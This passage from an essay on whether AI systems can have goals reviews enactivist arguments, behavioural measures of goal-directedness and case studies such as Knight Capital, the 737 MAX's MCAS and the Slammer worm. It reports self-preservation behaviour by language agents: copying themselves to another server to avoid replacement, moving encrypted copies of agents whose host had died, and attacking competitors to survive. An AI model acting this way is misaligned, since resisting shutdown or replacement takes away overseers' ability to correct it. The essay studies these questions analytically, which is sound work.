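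Enactivists and theorists with similar views disagree about whether a computer could meet the conditions. Jaeger grants that programs can emulate self-production, but he thinks it extremely unlikely that the result would be alive. Engineers design computers to keep software separate from hardware, whereas a cell's genes code for the enzymes that read them. Di Paolo and Thompson say that a model of an autonomous system is not itself autonomous, just as a model of a river is not a river. According to *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026), however, some other theorists count a system as autonomous if it keeps itself within the limits it needs to go on functioning. Some engineers are already trying to build in precariousness. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) treats it as a property that engineers can design into a machine and inspect, and classes disembodied language agents as lacking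 it.

*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) tried giving language models something to lose. The researchers ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks. Each call to the model used up part of a budget, and running out counted as death. No agent earned enough to keep going on a fixed starting balance of $600, so the researchers began paying an allowance of $15 a day. The first money any agent earned was $5, from a stranger who bought its book of essays.

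Masumori and colleagues found that the agents were much better at solving problems people gave them than at finding and solving the problems that mattered for their own survival. That fits the enactive view that a system can be skilled at tasks without maintaining itself. The agents also had few ways to earn money, since websites require phone numbers and proof that the user is human.

An enactivist could say that these agents were not really precarious, because the underlying model remains intact when the budget reaches zero. Even so, the agents did some of what one would expect of systems that valued survival. They devised a protocol for moving an encrypted copy of an agent elsewhere once the group agreed that its host machine was dead. It is hard to tell how much of this was spontaneous, because the researchers had deleted a standing instruction not to pursue self-preservation and had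 told the agents that they were artificial life. The researchers saw no attempts to escape containment or seize resources.

### Survival as a means and as an end

The Quanta article contrasts Di Paolo's view with that of Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who helped to develop neural networks. Hinton told the magazine that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can create subgoals will realise that it must survive to achieve the goals people gave it. Cannon quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's earlier version of this argument, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

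Di Paolo answers that a system that intrinsically cared would not put its user's goals ahead of its own existence. The article concludes that self-preservation has to be the core goal rather than a subgoal.

This is a good account of how an organism differs from a program, but it doesn't refute Hinton. He argues that an agent will act to stay in operation, for a reason that doesn't require it to care about anything. Whether that behaviour counts as real self-preservation is a question about the word "real". If the warehouse agent blocks its own shutdown to keep the number at 500, its owner can't switch it off, even though the agent isn't protecting its life.

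The distinction does predict a difference in behaviour. An agent that stays on only to keep the shelves stocked has no reason to resist if the owner replaces it with one that does the same job better, whereas an animal would resist anyway. Developers might be able to use this difference, but it won't help when the replacement will pursue a different goal, which is what an owner will want after discovering that an agent is misaligned.

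The article also criticizes Hinton's evidence. He had told a London audience about a chatbot that copied itself to another server after learning it would be replaced. The article objects that the researchers had told the chatbot to pursue its assigned goal at all costs, and had given it material that explained both the shutdown and how it might copy itself to the new server. That is a fair objection to Hinton's remark that such systems "want to survive like we do". It weakens his argument about subgoals less, because that argument concerns what an agent will do once it has a goal, wherever the goal came from. But a test with such an extreme instruction is poor evidence about ordinary errands, where users don't tell the system to put its goal above everything else.

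Melanie Mitchell, who rejected the paper clip story on other grounds, also doubts the derivation itself. She told the magazine that someone you ask for a cup of coffee doesn't start hoarding the world's resources or making sure that nobody can interfere. This shows that intelligent beings don't have to pursue goals that way. But people hold back partly because they care about many things besides the coffee, and an AI agent will hold back only if its training has given it something that restrains it similarly.

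Masumori and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment that doesn't fully fit either side's account. Masumori and Ikegami put language-model agents in a simulated world with scarce resources and found that the agents could put survival ahead of their assigned tasks, even attacking competitors. If survival were only a means to the task, the agents would have had little reason to sacrifice the task to it. They also had no precarious bodies that could explain the behavior. It more likely came from the human writing they learned from, in which characters who face death usually try to live, and the agents may have been imitating those characters.

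### Harm without a stake

The enactive argument makes a reasonable case that present AI systems have no intrinsic goals, but it doesn't show that they won't act as if they had them. *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, dismisses goal-like behaviour in AI as "a property of its training and not evidence of independent agency". Even if that is right, the system will still do what its training has disposed it to do.

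Several of the sceptics themselves warn that language models could be dangerous. Barandiaran and Almendros describe the models as automata that can carry out complicated operations in the world without supervision, and they warn that people who dismiss them as mere statistics overlook what they can do, including the risks. Mitchell told Quanta that if people let these systems act freely with access to a bank account, "even if they're just role-playing, it could still have catastrophic effects".

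Boudry points out that a virus doesn't want to kill anyone and can still do enormous damage. He also thinks that natural selection among self-replicating AI systems could, after millions of rounds, produce the autonomous drives he thinks AI lacks today. He therefore supports a ban on releasing such systems.

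## Goals defined by behaviour: feedback, the intentional stance and measurement

Some definitions of a goal don't require a system to have a living body or anything at stake. They depend only on what the system does, or would do if circumstances changed, which makes the functional sense of "goal" more exact. The weakest of these definitions dates from the Second World War.

### Purpose as the correction of errors

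During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a predictor for anti-aircraft guns. The device had to use tracking data to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when the shell reached it. The project failed, but Pickering explains in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that it led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of negative feedback, in which a system acts to reduce the difference between how things are and a target state.

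In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) built a general account of purpose on this idea. They called behaviour purposeless if it is "not interpreted as directed to a goal", and conceded that some readers might find this too vague to be useful. They concluded more firmly that negative feedback controls purposeful behaviour in both animals and machines. *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions* adds that the information going round such a loop matters, rather than the energy.

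The warehouse agent easily has a purpose in this sense. It reads a stock count of 430, compares it with the target of 500, orders 70 boxes, and later reads the count again. The feedback loop runs through a supplier, a lorry and the staff who unload it, but the definition doesn't require the agent to know about them. However, a ten-line reordering script would qualify too.

### Dennett's thermostat

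The philosopher Daniel Dennett asked when it is worth describing something as having goals. His *Intentional Systems* (1971) introduced the intentional system, one whose behaviour people can at least sometimes explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. He called this strategy the intentional stance. An observer works out what the system ought to believe and want, given its situation, and predicts that it will do whatever serves those wants.

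Dennett's simplest example is a thermostat. Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, spells out the description, in which the device noticed that the room had fallen below 65 degrees, wanted it back at 65, and therefore closed a switch. Dennett, in *True Believers*, grants that very little ties the thermostat's "beliefs" to heat, since the same mechanism connected to a float and a valve would regulate the water in a tank.

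Dennett then imagines giving the thermostat an eye that can spot shivering occupants, an ear so that people can tell it how cold they are, and enough geography to infer that Winnipeg in December is cold. He also lets it order fuel from the cheapest dealer. Each addition rules out some of the other jobs the device could have done equally well. Eventually only one interpretation fits in practice, although Dennett thinks others always remain possible in principle.

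The warehouse agent is close to this improved thermostat. Anyone who connected it to a water tank would notice the mismatch, because the agent would keep writing to stationery suppliers.

Bennett proposes a "unity condition" for when we are justified in saying that something has wants. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many sights and smells, and no single chemical explanation covers just those cases. Saying that it wants food unifies them. One simple mechanism explains everything a thermostat does, so saying that it wants something adds nothing. The agent's orders, complaints and changes of supplier seem to meet the condition. A single mechanism, token prediction, produces them all, but it would also produce a poem if someone asked for one, so it doesn't explain what these actions have in common.

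### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the intentional stance into a calculation. An observer records what a system does and compares two kinds of explanation. A device explanation is a rule that maps inputs directly to outputs. An agent explanation names a goal and assumes that the system mostly takes the best available action towards it. If the observer starts with no preference between the two, then

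P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

Here M_g is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all the agent explanations, and M_d is the same average over the device explanations.

A falling stone counts as a device, because Newton's laws explain why its path is a parabola and the claim that it "wants to reach the ground" doesn't. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are equally simple descriptions. The neural network from AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is at the other extreme. It only reacts to the position on the board, but describing it as a device would take an enormous list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is very short.

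Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle moving around a small grid with four coloured balloons. When the triangle ran in circles or turned at every wall, the calculation favoured a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 900 to 1 that it was an agent. It still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away.

In a quiet week, the warehouse agent's behaviour fits the rule "if the number is below 500, order the difference" just as well as it fits a goal. If a supplier runs out and the agent finds another, the goal becomes the more likely explanation, because it already covers such events, while the rule would need a new clause for each one.

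### Acting differently if the world worked differently

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define agents as systems that would change how they act if their actions affected the world differently. For example, a firm that learns its customers have become more sensitive to price will probably set a different price. The paper argues that observing what a system actually does is not enough to identify an agent, using the example of a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water, but it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

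Their main illustration is a mouse on ice, standing between two squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square 90% of the time, and the mouse ends up where it meant to go 75% of the time. If the experimenters start putting the cheese mostly on the left, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it will go left. It will also change direction if they leave the cheese alone but alter the ice so that the mouse usually slips the wrong way. The mouse counts as an agent because its choice depends on where its movement leads.

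The thermostat fails this test. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent. They treat reinforcement learning similarly. The training process adapts to how actions affect the world, but the network it produces generally doesn't, because its settings are fixed after training.

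To apply the test to the warehouse, suppose the supplier announces that it now counts in cartons of ten. The reordering script will order 70 as usual and receive 700 boxes. If the agent reads the announcement and orders 7, it has adapted, although nobody has retrained it. One could object that the network followed the same fixed policy throughout and only received a new input. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) criticises the definition on a closely related point. It shows that one can draw essentially the same causal model in two ways, and that the procedure finds an agent in only one of them.

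### A number for goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues replace the yes-or-no verdict with a quantity called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It expresses how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by assuming that it chooses at random. The goal takes the form of a utility function U, which gives every outcome a score. The formula is

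MEG_U(π) = max over π* of E_π [ Σ_D ( log π*(D | Pa_D) − log (1/n_D) ) ]

The policy π gives the probability that the system chooses each option. The sum runs over the system's decisions D. Pa_D is what the system observes before a decision, and n_D is the number of options it has. Each π* is a model of a system that pursues U with some level of success and is otherwise as random as possible, with randomness measured by entropy. E_π is the average over the system's actual behaviour, and taking the maximum selects the model that best predicts that behaviour.

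Suppose the warehouse agent has to choose between a supplier that has paper clips and one that has run out, and picks the right one 90% of the time. Give the right choice a score of 1 and the wrong one 0. For a single decision like this, the model policies choose each option with a probability proportional to e^(βU), where a larger β means more consistent pursuit of the goal. The best model has to match the 90%, which makes β equal to ln 9, or about 2.2. Its average log probability, minus that of a coin toss, is

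0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 − ln ½ ≈ −0.325 + 0.693 ≈ 0.37

This is ln 2 minus the entropy of the agent's choices, in units called nats. An agent that tosses a coin scores 0, and one that always chooses correctly scores 0.69. In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19.

The score measures evidence, so it adds up over repeated decisions. If the agent chooses correctly in nine of ten decisions, that record is about 40 times as probable under the best model as under coin-tossing. An agent scores zero for any goal it can't affect, such as good weather. An agent that always picked the empty supplier would also score 0.69, because its choices would be just as predictable from the goal. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such an agent a negative score instead.

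### What measurements of language models have found

A system can miss a target because it isn't trying or because it isn't able. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these by measuring how much of its ability a model uses. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool with random errors that it could average out by measuring repeatedly. The researchers first tested how accurately each model could measure a block when that was its only job. They then calculated how tall a tower each model should build with that accuracy, and compared this with the height of the tower it built. A model that used its full ability would score 1, and one that chose blocks at random would score 0.

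Most of the eight models scored below 1 on at least some tasks. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was only a step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but then measured each one only once. A prompt telling the model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that the test measured a fairly stable trait.

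These models are now well out of date. METR's newer tests show that agents can finish a day's programming, so those agents must be better at sticking to a task. The study also covered only goals that the researchers put in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to give short answers and finish quickly, which would conflict with careful measuring. A low score for the user's goal could therefore partly reflect a strong tendency towards something else.

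In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B text maps of small mazes and asked it to reach a goal square one step at a time. The model made more mistakes in larger and more complicated mazes, but rotating or mirroring a maze made no significant difference, so it wasn't relying on accidental features of the layout. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and got through every time.

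Then the researchers removed the door and left the key. The model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards it. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The user's goal explains most of what the model did, but a habit from training also affected its route. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (Ward, 2025) raises a similar concern, that language models can change their behaviour in response to irrelevant details of a prompt. Ward ascribes agency to a system to the extent that it adapts robustly, across a range of environments, to achieve coherent goals.

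Arghal and colleagues also trained small classifiers to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. The reconstructed map was blurry but usually placed the goal within two squares of its true position. On average, about 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on this map. Many of the errors therefore look like competent navigation with an inaccurate map, although an observer who saw only the moves could have thought they were aimless. It is less certain that the model uses this map to choose its moves, because altering the activity in a single layer didn't change the moves.

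### A ball, a river and a missile

A common objection to behavioural definitions is that they attribute goals to too many things. A ball rolling downhill ends up at the bottom, so one could say that reaching the bottom is its goal. Orseau and colleagues can reply that physics predicts the ball's path better than a goal does, and Kenton and colleagues that the ball wouldn't roll any differently if rolling led somewhere else. MEG is more vulnerable to the objection because its result depends on what the modeller chooses to call a decision and an outcome. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that any system without randomness gets the maximum score if the "outcome" is its own actions, so they say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would reveal little.

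A river is a harder case than a ball because it gets past obstacles. If someone dams it, the water rises until it spills over or finds another way down. But the water at each point responds only to the slope and pressure there, not to the position of the sea. The river therefore ends in any deep enough basin in its path, as the Jordan does in the Dead Sea, and someone who dug such a basin would not have to do anything more to stop it. A homing missile receives a signal that depends on where its target is. It turns when the target turns and steers back when a gust pushes it off course, so anyone trying to stop it has to keep ahead of its corrections.

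Robustness comes in degrees, though. If a mechanic connects the missile's fins the wrong way round, the missile will steer away from the target, just as the thermostat goes on cooling a cold room. The warehouse agent might adjust to a comparable change, because it can read the supplier's announcement or notice that 700 boxes have arrived. The more kinds of interference a system can overcome, the more informative it is to say that it has a goal, and the harder the system is to stop. A goal in this sense may be enough for some steps of the argument about AI risk but not for others.

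### The observer and the list of candidates

Critics also complain that these definitions depend on the observer. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) quotes Dennett's later standard, on which anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance" is by definition an intentional system. List expects many people to object that whether something is an agent would then depend on who is observing it. Orseau and colleagues accept that their probability is subjective and reflects the observer's background knowledge.

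Dennett argues that the patterns are real even though seeing them requires a certain stance. He imagines a Martian who can calculate the movement of every particle but has no idea that people have beliefs. An Earthling overhears a woman on the telephone to her husband, who is bringing his boss home to dinner, and predicts that two people will arrive within the hour with a bottle of wine. The Martian can predict the same arrival only by tracing the exact route of the car, and would find the Earthling's success miraculous. *The intentional stance* describes such patterns as asserting themselves "with great vigor, absorbing physical perturbations". Similarly, whether the warehouse shelves fill up again after a supplier fails does not depend on whether people call the agent's target a goal.

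A more practical difficulty is that someone has to supply the candidate goal. Orseau and colleagues compared only four, one for each balloon. MacDermott and colleagues can search a large family of utility functions automatically. In one experiment, they rewarded an agent for reaching any of several squares, and the search found that a narrower goal, a preference for the nearest squares, fitted its behaviour better. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, avoid naming a goal. They ask whether a policy looks more like the solution to a randomly chosen reward function than like a random policy, and they tried a related method on the language model LLaMA-2-7B.

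Neither approach helps if the system is pursuing a goal that nobody thought to measure. MacDermott and colleagues also warn that their score describes behaviour only under the conditions of the test. During training, the coin-collecting agent would have scored highly for the goal "get the coin", because that goal fitted its behaviour as well as the one it had learned.

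## Harm done by optimization without understanding

The embodiment argument depends on the premise that only contentful goals are dangerous. One way to check this is to examine the damage caused by machines that nobody credits with understanding anything. Investigators have reconstructed four such cases in detail: a broker's order router, a control system on an airliner, a computer worm, and a program that sold stock futures. The ranked feeds of social media are a fifth case, though the evidence is less certain. Some of these systems had functional goals about as minimal as a thermostat's, and the deadliest barely had one.

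### Harm without a target

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router took in customers' orders, split them into smaller ones where necessary, and sent them to the exchanges. On 1 August 2012 the router ran out of control for 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to code that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never removed.

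That code had once counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step to another part of the router and didn't test whether the old code still worked without it. In July 2012, a technician installed new software on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. The new software reused a switch that had formerly turned on the old code. When orders arrived with the switch set, the seven updated servers handled them correctly, but the eighth ran the old code, which, without the count, kept sending orders to the exchanges after the customers' orders were complete.

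The old code turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it had not meant to sell, and it lost more than $460 million on them. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume while the price moved by more than 10%, so some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have and some got better ones.

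Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the orders were complete, but that information never reached the router. The simple reordering script in the warehouse would fail in the same way if its stock number froze at 430. It would order 70 boxes at every check until somebody noticed. Knight's old code had a small functional goal while its count worked, which was to fill an order and then stop. The harm began when the code lost the count and was no longer steering towards any outcome.

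The Boeing 737 MAX's MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) used a vane on the side of the aircraft to measure the angle of attack, which is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If the reading was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had two of these vanes, but MCAS relied on one at a time, so it responded to that vane's reading even if the reading was wrong.

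The American aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), explains how this could go wrong. Pilots could raise the nose by pressing an electric trim switch, which moved the stabiliser back. When they released the switch, MCAS reset, and if the reading was still high, it pushed the nose down again five seconds later. Each push moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount regardless of its position, so several pushes could add up to more than the pilots could counter by pulling back on the controls.

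On 29 October 2018 Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a replacement vane that read about 21 degrees too high because an earlier repair had left it miscalibrated. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by the KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, records that MCAS pushed the nose down 21 times in a little over five minutes, and that the pilots trimmed it up again each time. The captain then handed control to the first officer, most of whose corrections lasted only a second or two. In less than a minute the stabiliser setting fell from 5.4 units to 0.3. By the end the first officer was pulling on the control column with 93 pounds of force, and the aircraft was descending at more than 10,000 feet a minute. All 189 people on board died.

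Less than five months later, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa. Key.Aero's *Ethiopian 737 MAX crash report criticised* gives the death toll as 157. The NTSB, the American accident investigator, found that something, most likely a bird, had knocked the vane off, and that the false readings made MCAS pitch the nose down repeatedly until the aircraft hit the ground.

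Investigators disagree about how much MCAS was to blame. Fear of Landing's *Controversy Surrounds Final Report on Ethiopian flight 302* quotes the Ethiopian report, which gives MCAS's repeated inputs, triggered by the false reading, as the most probable cause. The NTSB wanted the report to also include the crew's handling of the emergency. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* notes that the official report on the Indonesian accident listed nine contributing factors, including reliance on a single sensor. None of the disputed factors is a reason to attribute more understanding to MCAS.

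Orseau, McGill and Legg's calculation would probably classify MCAS as a device, because one short rule predicts all 21 pushes. MCAS pushed the nose down if the reading was high and five seconds had passed since the pilot released the switch. The faulty vane's reading stayed too high whatever the aircraft did. With a working vane, the reading would have fallen as the nose came down, and MCAS would have acted somewhat like a thermostat.

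### A worm that took in almost nothing

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone's help. Slammer, which began spreading on 25 January 2003, got in through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. Microsoft had released a fix six months earlier, but many owners hadn't installed it. The worm was 376 bytes long, about the size of a short paragraph. In *Inside the Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) explain that each infected machine sent copies to random addresses as fast as its connection allowed, without waiting for replies.

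A worm of this type spreads like an epidemic, at a rate of

dI/dt = K · I · (1 − I/N)

Here I is the number of infected machines, N is the number that can catch the worm, and K is the rate at which one infected machine initially infects others. The term in brackets shrinks as more copies go to machines that already have the worm. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), by the same researchers, gives the early doubling time as 8.5 seconds, so K was about 0.08 per second. If nothing had slowed the worm, one infected machine would have become 75,000 after about 16 doublings, in a little over two minutes. Code Red, a 2001 worm, took 37 minutes to double.

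Slammer's own traffic clogged the network and slowed the worm's spread, but it still reached more than 90% of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Moore and colleagues recorded nearly 75,000 infected addresses and think the true number was higher.

Slammer's traffic alone caused cancelled flights, cash machine failures and interference with elections, although the worm carried no instructions to damage anything. In Bellevue, Washington, the emergency call service lost the use of its data-entry terminals.

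The worm also got into Davis-Besse, a nuclear power plant in Ohio. It infected a consultant's company and reached the plant through a connection the consultant had set up, which bypassed the owner's firewall. The firewall would have kept the worm out. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC (2003), reported in a notice to plant operators that the plant's safety display was out for 4 hours and 50 minutes and its process computer for 6 hours and 9 minutes. According to CBS News, operators use the two systems to monitor pressure and temperature during accidents.

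The worm did not endanger the public, because the plant had already been shut down for almost a year and the worm did not affect the systems that control and protect the reactor. NRC rules require plants to isolate safety equipment from other systems or allow it only to send data to them (NRC, 2003). Those rules limited the damage, and would have done so regardless of what had entered the network.

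Slammer's author wanted it to spread, but very little in the worm's behaviour suggests that the worm itself had that goal. It used the machine's clock to choose a starting point for its random numbers and took in hardly anything else about its surroundings. Its author had also made mistakes in the arithmetic that generated those numbers, so each copy cycled through only some of the internet's addresses and never reached the rest. A system steering towards the widest possible spread would have corrected this, or at least slowed down when its own traffic began to get in the way, but Slammer did neither.

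### Programs that steer by a number

The selling program in the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 more plausibly had a goal of its own. US investors were already nervous that day about Greek government debt. In the afternoon, a mutual fund company set out to sell about $4.1 billion worth of futures on the S&P 500 share index (75,000 E-mini contracts). The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time", according to a joint report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues.

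Such a rule is meant to sell more when the market can absorb more, but trading volume can be high even when there are few willing buyers. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), which reproduces an edited summary of the report, describes how high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within moments, passed the same contracts back and forth. In one 14-second stretch, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. Every resale counted as volume, and the program sold faster as volume rose.

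The program's own sales increase the volume that determines how much it sells next. Suppose that each contract it sells is resold four times within the minute. One sale then adds five trades to the volume, and 9% of five is 0.45, so the program would sell an extra 0.45 contracts in the next minute. With eleven resales, it would sell an extra 1.08. Each sale would then lead to more than one further sale, and the selling would accelerate until the program ran out of contracts or the number of resales fell.

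The same company had once made a sale of similar size partly by hand and partly with programs that took price and time into account. It took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts that way. This time, selling 75,000 took 20 minutes, and in four and a half of those minutes the price of the E-mini fell by more than 5%.

The trouble then spread to individual shares. The sudden falls caused many firms' automated systems to pause, and some firms withdrew from the market altogether. With hardly any real offers left, some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those of minutes earlier, but they did not cancel sales made at half price.

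It is uncertain how much of this the selling program caused, though it put heavy pressure on a market that was already fragile. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, said in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit". While prices were falling, the program sold about 35,000 contracts, whereas sellers other than short-term middlemen sold more than 80,000 in total. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders didn't change their trading pattern when prices fell. These traders and the other middlemen never held more than 6,000 contracts combined, so they couldn't have absorbed a sale of 75,000 for long.

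Unlike Knight's router, this program was working as designed. It measured the trading volume and adjusted its selling rate to match, and it would have done the same in a quiet market or a frantic one until it had sold everything. That is a functional goal, although a very limited one. Of the four documented cases, this is the closest to the paper clip story, because the program followed its instructions and did damage by ignoring something they left out, the sale price, which its owners presumably cared about.

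Social media feeds pursue their targets more flexibly. A feed that ranks posts by engagement uses a model trained to predict what each user will click on, watch or reply to, and puts the posts with the highest predicted engagement at the top. If users lose interest in holiday photos and start replying to political arguments, the next round of training will shift the feed towards arguments, without anyone at the company deciding that it should. Kenton and colleagues would probably count such a feed, together with its training process, as an agent, because it would learn to show different posts if posts affected people differently.

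Harm from the feed is harder to establish than harm in the other cases. A user who sees many angry posts may have been angry to begin with, so researchers have to assign different feeds to people at random to tell whether the feed caused the anger. Even then, an experiment that lasts a few weeks could miss a change that happens slowly or spreads through friends who aren't taking part. The feed is so far much weaker evidence of harm than the two aircraft crashes, although it is the clearest example of optimisation among the five cases.

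### How people stopped them

These cases refute the premise as it stands, because a system with no contentful goals can be deadly. Landslides also kill people without understanding anything, but these machines did harm through channels that people had deliberately given them, such as access to an exchange or control of a stabiliser. The selling program did so while successfully holding to its target.

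People were at fault in both cases. The SEC blamed Knight for having no adequate controls on what its router sent out, and said that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the episode. Boeing made MCAS depend on a single sensor. But this doesn't help the sceptic much, because people who worry about misaligned AI also expect the fault to lie with developers who failed to foresee what their system would do.

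A sceptic's better reply is to fall back on the competence claim, which is that a system without understanding may do harm but can't keep going once people try to stop it. The four documented cases fit this reply well.

Knight's staff at first made things worse. While looking for the cause, with the router still trading, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers still had the old code, which then started sending orders from them too. This happened because the staff had misread the problem, not because of anything the router did. They had also missed warnings in 97 automatic e-mails that Knight's system sent before the market opened. The e-mails mentioned the old code by name, but staff didn't usually read messages of that type.

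Slammer was easy to recognise, and within an hour many network operators were blocking its traffic. This eased congestion, but by then the worm had infected almost every machine it could. Staff at Davis-Besse removed it by shutting down the server, which worked because the worm existed only in the machine's working memory. They then installed Microsoft's fix and reconnected the server.

In the flash crash, the futures exchange's safeguard stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and then began to recover. The selling program kept selling until about 2:51 p.m., when prices were rising fast. It did not work around the pause or make up for it.

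MCAS repeatedly undid the pilots' corrections because they reset it each time they released the trim switch. This made it look the most like an opponent, but it had no other way of moving the stabiliser if they cut off the electric trim. A different crew had met the same fault on the same aircraft the day before. The Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019) describes how a third pilot, who happened to be travelling in the cockpit, helped them deal with it. Following the checklist for a runaway stabiliser, they switched off the electric trim and landed safely. The aircraft's log did not record that they had needed the checklist, and Boeing had not told airlines or pilots that MCAS existed.

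Knowing how to stop a system is not always enough. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered crews to use a revised version of the runaway stabiliser procedure, but the Ethiopian Airlines crew still lost control four months later. The FAA concluded that safety should not depend on how quickly a crew reacts. It grounded the 737 MAX on 13 March 2019 and approved its return only after Boeing changed the software. MCAS now compares the readings from both angle-of-attack vanes, pushes the nose down only once each time the angle becomes too high, and always leaves the pilots enough control to raise the nose.

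Most of the damage in these cases came from speed. The SEC observed that fast automated trading can "turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event", and Moore and colleagues saw no way for human administrators to respond in time to a worm like Slammer. But the damage was also limited, because the selling program had 75,000 contracts to sell, the worm ran out of vulnerable machines, and none of the four systems changed its behaviour when people moved to stop it. These cases are good evidence that a system can do harm without understanding, but not that it can cause a catastrophe without understanding, because that may depend on whether it can stay ahead of the people who intervene.

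Unlike them, the warehouse agent can switch to another supplier without anyone having planned it. Slammer could not have done anything comparable. Moore and colleagues warned that a more sophisticated worm might stop sending once it had spread, and then sit unnoticed on tens of thousands of machines. The worm's author would have had to plan this in advance, whereas an agent that can look for ways around an obstacle might find such a tactic by itself.

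## What a text-trained system's goals are about

The warehouse agent also differs from Slammer, a worm with no internal state that could plausibly be about the computers it infected. A language model has many states that affect what it writes about boxes, and one of them might be a goal. To count as a contentful goal, that state would have to be about boxes and not just the word "box".

Written words get their meaning from people's thoughts, but thoughts can't all get their meaning from other thoughts. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, asks how a thought about dinner connects to quantities of pasta, and admits that philosophers have not agreed on an answer. The main candidates here are teleosemantics, in which a state's content depends on what evolution or learning selected it to do, and causal-historical theories, in which what a word refers to depends on the chain of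 users through which it reached the speaker.

### Content from selection

Any theory of content has to allow for mistakes. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it, but smoke can't be wrong about anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down a street and mistakes it for a cat. The crumpled paper caused the person's mental state, but that state is about cats, so the cause of a mental state on a particular occasion doesn't determine what the state is about.

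Teleosemantics explains how a mental state can be mistaken by comparing it to a bodily organ. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because pumping blood kept earlier animals alive, and a heart that fails to pump still has that function. In the same way, a mental state can have the function of tracking cats and fail to track them.

Ruth Millikan's 1984 theory of this kind starts from whatever uses the state. A honeybee's dance sends other bees in a certain direction. Flying there has helped bees survive only when there was nectar there, so the dance is about where the nectar is. Fred Dretske gave learning the central role. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, illustrates Dretske's view with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. One state of the bird's visual system correlates with red pellets, and because of this, learning connects the state to pecking. The state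 then represents red pellets. Shea accepts both natural selection and learning from feedback as sources of functions, so the theory can be applied to machines.

Coelho Mollo and Millière draw two conditions for referential grounding from this work. A state must carry information about something in the world, and evolution, learning or training must have favoured the state because it carries that information. A language model easily meets the information condition. Clerks wrote about boxes they had counted, and the model learned from what they wrote, so some of its states correlate with facts about the boxes. Most people who talk about enriched uranium rely on a similar chain, because they have never been near any. The selection condition is harder to meet, because a model's training seems to reward it only for producing the right text.

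### What each stage of training selects for

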